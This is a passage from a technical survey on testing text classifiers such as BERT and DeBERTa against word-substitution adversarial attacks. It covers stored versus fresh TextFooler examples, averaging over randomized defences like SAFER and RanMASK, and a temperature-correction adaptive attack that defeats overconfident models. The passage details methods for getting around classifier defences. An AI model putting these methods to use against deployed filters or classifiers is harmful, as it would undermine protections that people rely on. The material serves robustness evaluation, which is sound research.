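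The best search can also change with the query budget. A version of BFF that expanded two texts at a time did worse than the standard one up to 2,000 queries, but Ivgi and Berant think it could do better with more queries. Hou and colleagues found that TextGrad's success rate kept rising with more rounds of optimisation. On short texts, testing every allowed combination of substitutions avoids this dependence on the search and its budget.

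### Stored examples and fresh attacks

Testing a new model on adversarial examples saved from an old one takes much less computation than attacking the new model directly. Yoo and Qi did both for BERT trained with A2T, and their results show how much the two tests can differ. The saved examples had all fooled ordinary BERT. For the fresh attacks, the table gives the percentage of correctly classified texts that the model still got right under attack, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

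| Data | A2T model, stored TextFooler examples | A2T model, fresh TextFooler attack | Ordinary model, fresh TextFooler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 34.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 42.1% | 44.1% |
| MR | 57.6% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 7.8% | 2.5% |

On IMDB, the two tests of the A2T model give results 60 points apart. On Yelp, the stored examples suggest an increase from 0% to 87%, but the fresh attack succeeded slightly more often against the A2T model than against ordinary BERT.

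Part of the problem is that the stored examples were collected because ordinary BERT fails on them, so it scores 0% and almost any other model will do better. Si and colleagues' experiment showed that changing only the random seed can make most of TextFooler's examples fail, and many of them probably lie just across the old model's decision boundary. The fresh attack starts from the original text and uses the new model's scores to find that model's boundary.

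Stored examples can still reveal failures. If a stored example is correctly labeled and fools the new model, it is a real adversarial example for that model and belongs in the joint count. If stored examples fool the model more often than a comparable fresh attack does, something is probably wrong with the fresh attack.

### How gains shrink under a stronger attack

Zhou and colleagues' preprint on DNE includes two simpler defences as baselines. One is adversarial training, and the other replaces every word with a random synonym, both in training and in use, and combines the predictions for several random versions of the text. The table gives both baselines' accuracy on IMDB, in percent, under the genetic attack with and without its language-model filter.

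| Model | Undefended, filtered / unfiltered | Adversarial training, filtered / unfiltered | Random substitution, filtered / unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 1.2 / 0.4 | 80.0 / 77.2 | 36.2 / 9.2 |
| CNN | 4.2 / 2.0 | 76.0 / 72.0 | 36.5 / 13.3 |
| LSTM | 2.1 / 0.0 | 56.6 / 32.0 | 40.5 / 8.1 |

With the filter off, the LSTM gains 32.0 points from adversarial training instead of 54.5, and the bag-of-words model gains 8.8 points from random substitution instead of 35.0. Adversarial training remains effective on the other two architectures, so the LSTM's result isn't typical of the method.

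On average, the filter leaves about three of a word's eight synonyms. In a text with ten replaceable words, that cuts the number of allowed versions from about 3.5 billion to 630,000. Some of the extra adversarial examples may be invalid.

A stronger attack can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. With BERT on SNLI, random substitution kept 72.7% accuracy under PWWS and DNE kept 71.7%. Under the unfiltered genetic attack, random substitution fell to 27.0% and DNE to 61.6%.

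### Attacking a defence that samples at random

A defence's random changes add noise to the scores that guide an attack. Averaging n runs reduces it:

```
noise in the difference between two averages  =  s · √(2/n)
```

Here s is the standard deviation of a single score. Suppose s is 0.10 and a damaging synonym lowers the correct label's average probability by 0.02. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

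| Runs averaged | Noise in the difference | Chance that the damaging synonym scores lower than a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.035 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.007 | 99.8% |

Choosing among many candidates makes this error larger. Out of 50 harmless synonyms, the one with the lowest single score will typically be about 0.22 below its true average, eleven times the real effect, so a search that picks the lowest score is choosing by noise. A tester can estimate s by running the defence repeatedly on one text, then increase n until the noise is well below the effect of a typical swap.

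Li and colleagues averaged SAFER's predictions over 100 random versions of each text on AG News but only 16 on IMDB. Under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 12.7 points higher than undefended BERT's on AG News and 29.2 points higher on IMDB. The datasets differ in other ways, but some of the larger gain on IMDB could come from noise that more averaging would remove.

Gradient-based attacks need the same correction. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) averages the gradients from 16 backward passes through a randomised speech recogniser (expectation over transformation). Voting adds another obstacle because a vote count has no useful gradient. *RS-Del* (2023), which defends classifiers by randomly deleting parts of the input, adapts gradient attacks by averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies.

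Voting also misleads attacks that use only scores, as the SAFER results showed. Li and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News with two masking rates. Undefended BERT had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler.

| Share of words masked | Clean | TextFooler, voting | TextFooler, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5% | 68.6% | 21.5% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 47.9% | 37.9% |

Light masking looks far better than heavy masking with voting, but it is barely better than no defence with averaged scores. Masking 5% of the words rarely changes a prediction, so the votes are nearly unanimous. *MaskPure* (2024), which masks words and then fills in the gaps, also reports higher accuracy with voting than with averaging, and it calls for attacks that work against voting. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) proposes such attacks for ensembles of image classifiers. Li and colleagues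 knew of no effective attack on voting in text classifiers.

Randomness can also make a defence look too weak. If a defence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misclassifying a text on each run, an attack that makes 1,000 queries on such texts has a 63% chance of producing at least one error, even if no substitution does any harm. The tester should rerun the defence on each text that the attack returns, perhaps 100 times, and report how often it fails. Such chance errors may explain why, in the DNE preprint, random substitution left BERT less accurate on SNLI under the filtered genetic attack (42.7%) than no defence did (56.7%).

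### When extreme confidence hides a weakness

A defence without randomness can also disrupt an attack's search. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* using an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets.

Suppose the correct label's logit is 40 points above the other label's, and substituting a synonym cuts the lead to 30. The correct label's probability is so close to 1 before and after the substitution that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1 both times, so the substitution appears to have no effect. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature makes the difference measurable. At a temperature of 20, the leads become 2 and 1.5, and the probabilities become 88% and 82%.

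The adaptive attack has three steps:

1. It chooses the temperature that makes the model's probabilities fit the correct labels of a set of clean texts.
2. It divides the model's logits by this temperature and runs an ordinary attack on the result.
3. It gives the altered texts to the original model and counts the errors.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which label scores highest, so the original model also misclassifies any altered text that the rescaled model misclassifies.

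Raina and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on MR. They deliberately made one ordinary model overconfident by changing its temperature after training. Other models became overconfident because their training rescaled every gradient to a standard length. Each pair gives accuracy in percent before and after the temperature correction.

| Training | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
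| Ordinary, no correction needed | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 54.4 / 17.8 | 59.3 / 20.5 |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 47.2 / 18.8 | 53.0 / 21.4 |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 58.0 / 17.7 | 64.5 / 25.2 |
| ASCC, rescaled gradients | 54.3 / 15.1 | 64.0 / 23.5 |

The second row is the clearest evidence, because that model gives every text the same label as the ordinary model, yet its measured accuracy under TextFooler tripled. With two labels, temperature can't change the order in which TextFooler ranks its candidates, so rounding presumably defeated the attack. If so, a tester could also avoid the problem by guiding the search with differences between logits instead of probabilities.

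The ASCC row needs some caution because its corrected results and clean accuracy match those of ASCC without rescaled gradients to the second decimal, which is very unlikely for separately trained models. The PGD row shows the same collapse and doesn't have this problem. Raina and colleagues report similar trends for BERT and RoBERTa and on two other datasets.

They also attacked one overconfident model with examples built against the ordinary model. These lowered its accuracy more than the direct attack had, but less than the temperature correction did. As described earlier, it is a warning sign when old examples do more damage than a fresh attack.

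Clean texts alone may not give the right temperature for an underconfident model. Raina and colleagues built one with an average confidence of 50.00007%. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 21.9% with the temperature set on clean texts, as is usual, and 17.8% when they searched directly for the most damaging temperature. That search runs an attack at each temperature it tries, so they recommend the usual method, which takes less computation, as a minimum for every robustness test.

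After the correction, PGD training was still 4.8 points ahead of ordinary training under PWWS, but it had no advantage under TextFooler. Training at a high temperature, which pushes the model to move the labels' logits further apart, helped more. With a training temperature of 200 and no adversarial examples, corrected accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Adding ASCC made little difference, giving 27.4% under TextFooler and 30.9% under PWWS. TextFooler still fooled all these models on more than two thirds of the reviews they had classified correctly.

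### Claims that still need an adaptive test

A non-exhaustive search found no adaptive evaluation from 2025 or 2026 of a classifier trained to resist word substitution. The nearest work is *RedHerring Attack* (2025), a word-level attack on detectors, which flag suspicious texts before they reach a classifier. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and *S-GBT* use standard attacks and report accuracy under each separately.

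Several strong results from earlier sections are therefore provisional:

- ATFL needs a temperature correction as well as a longer search, because logit pairing may have flattened its scores.
- DNE needs a test that averages many more than 16 mixtures, or one that switches the random mixing off.
- FreeLB++ has not faced the temperature correction in the studies covered here. Raina and colleagues tested only the original FreeLB, whose gain under TextFooler was less than two points.
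- PURE and the growth-bound methods need attacks that use gradients through the whole defended model. The strongest attack in *WADBERT*'s tests was the one that used gradients.

IBP's certificates need no adaptive test for the substitutions they cover, but a tester still has to try other words.
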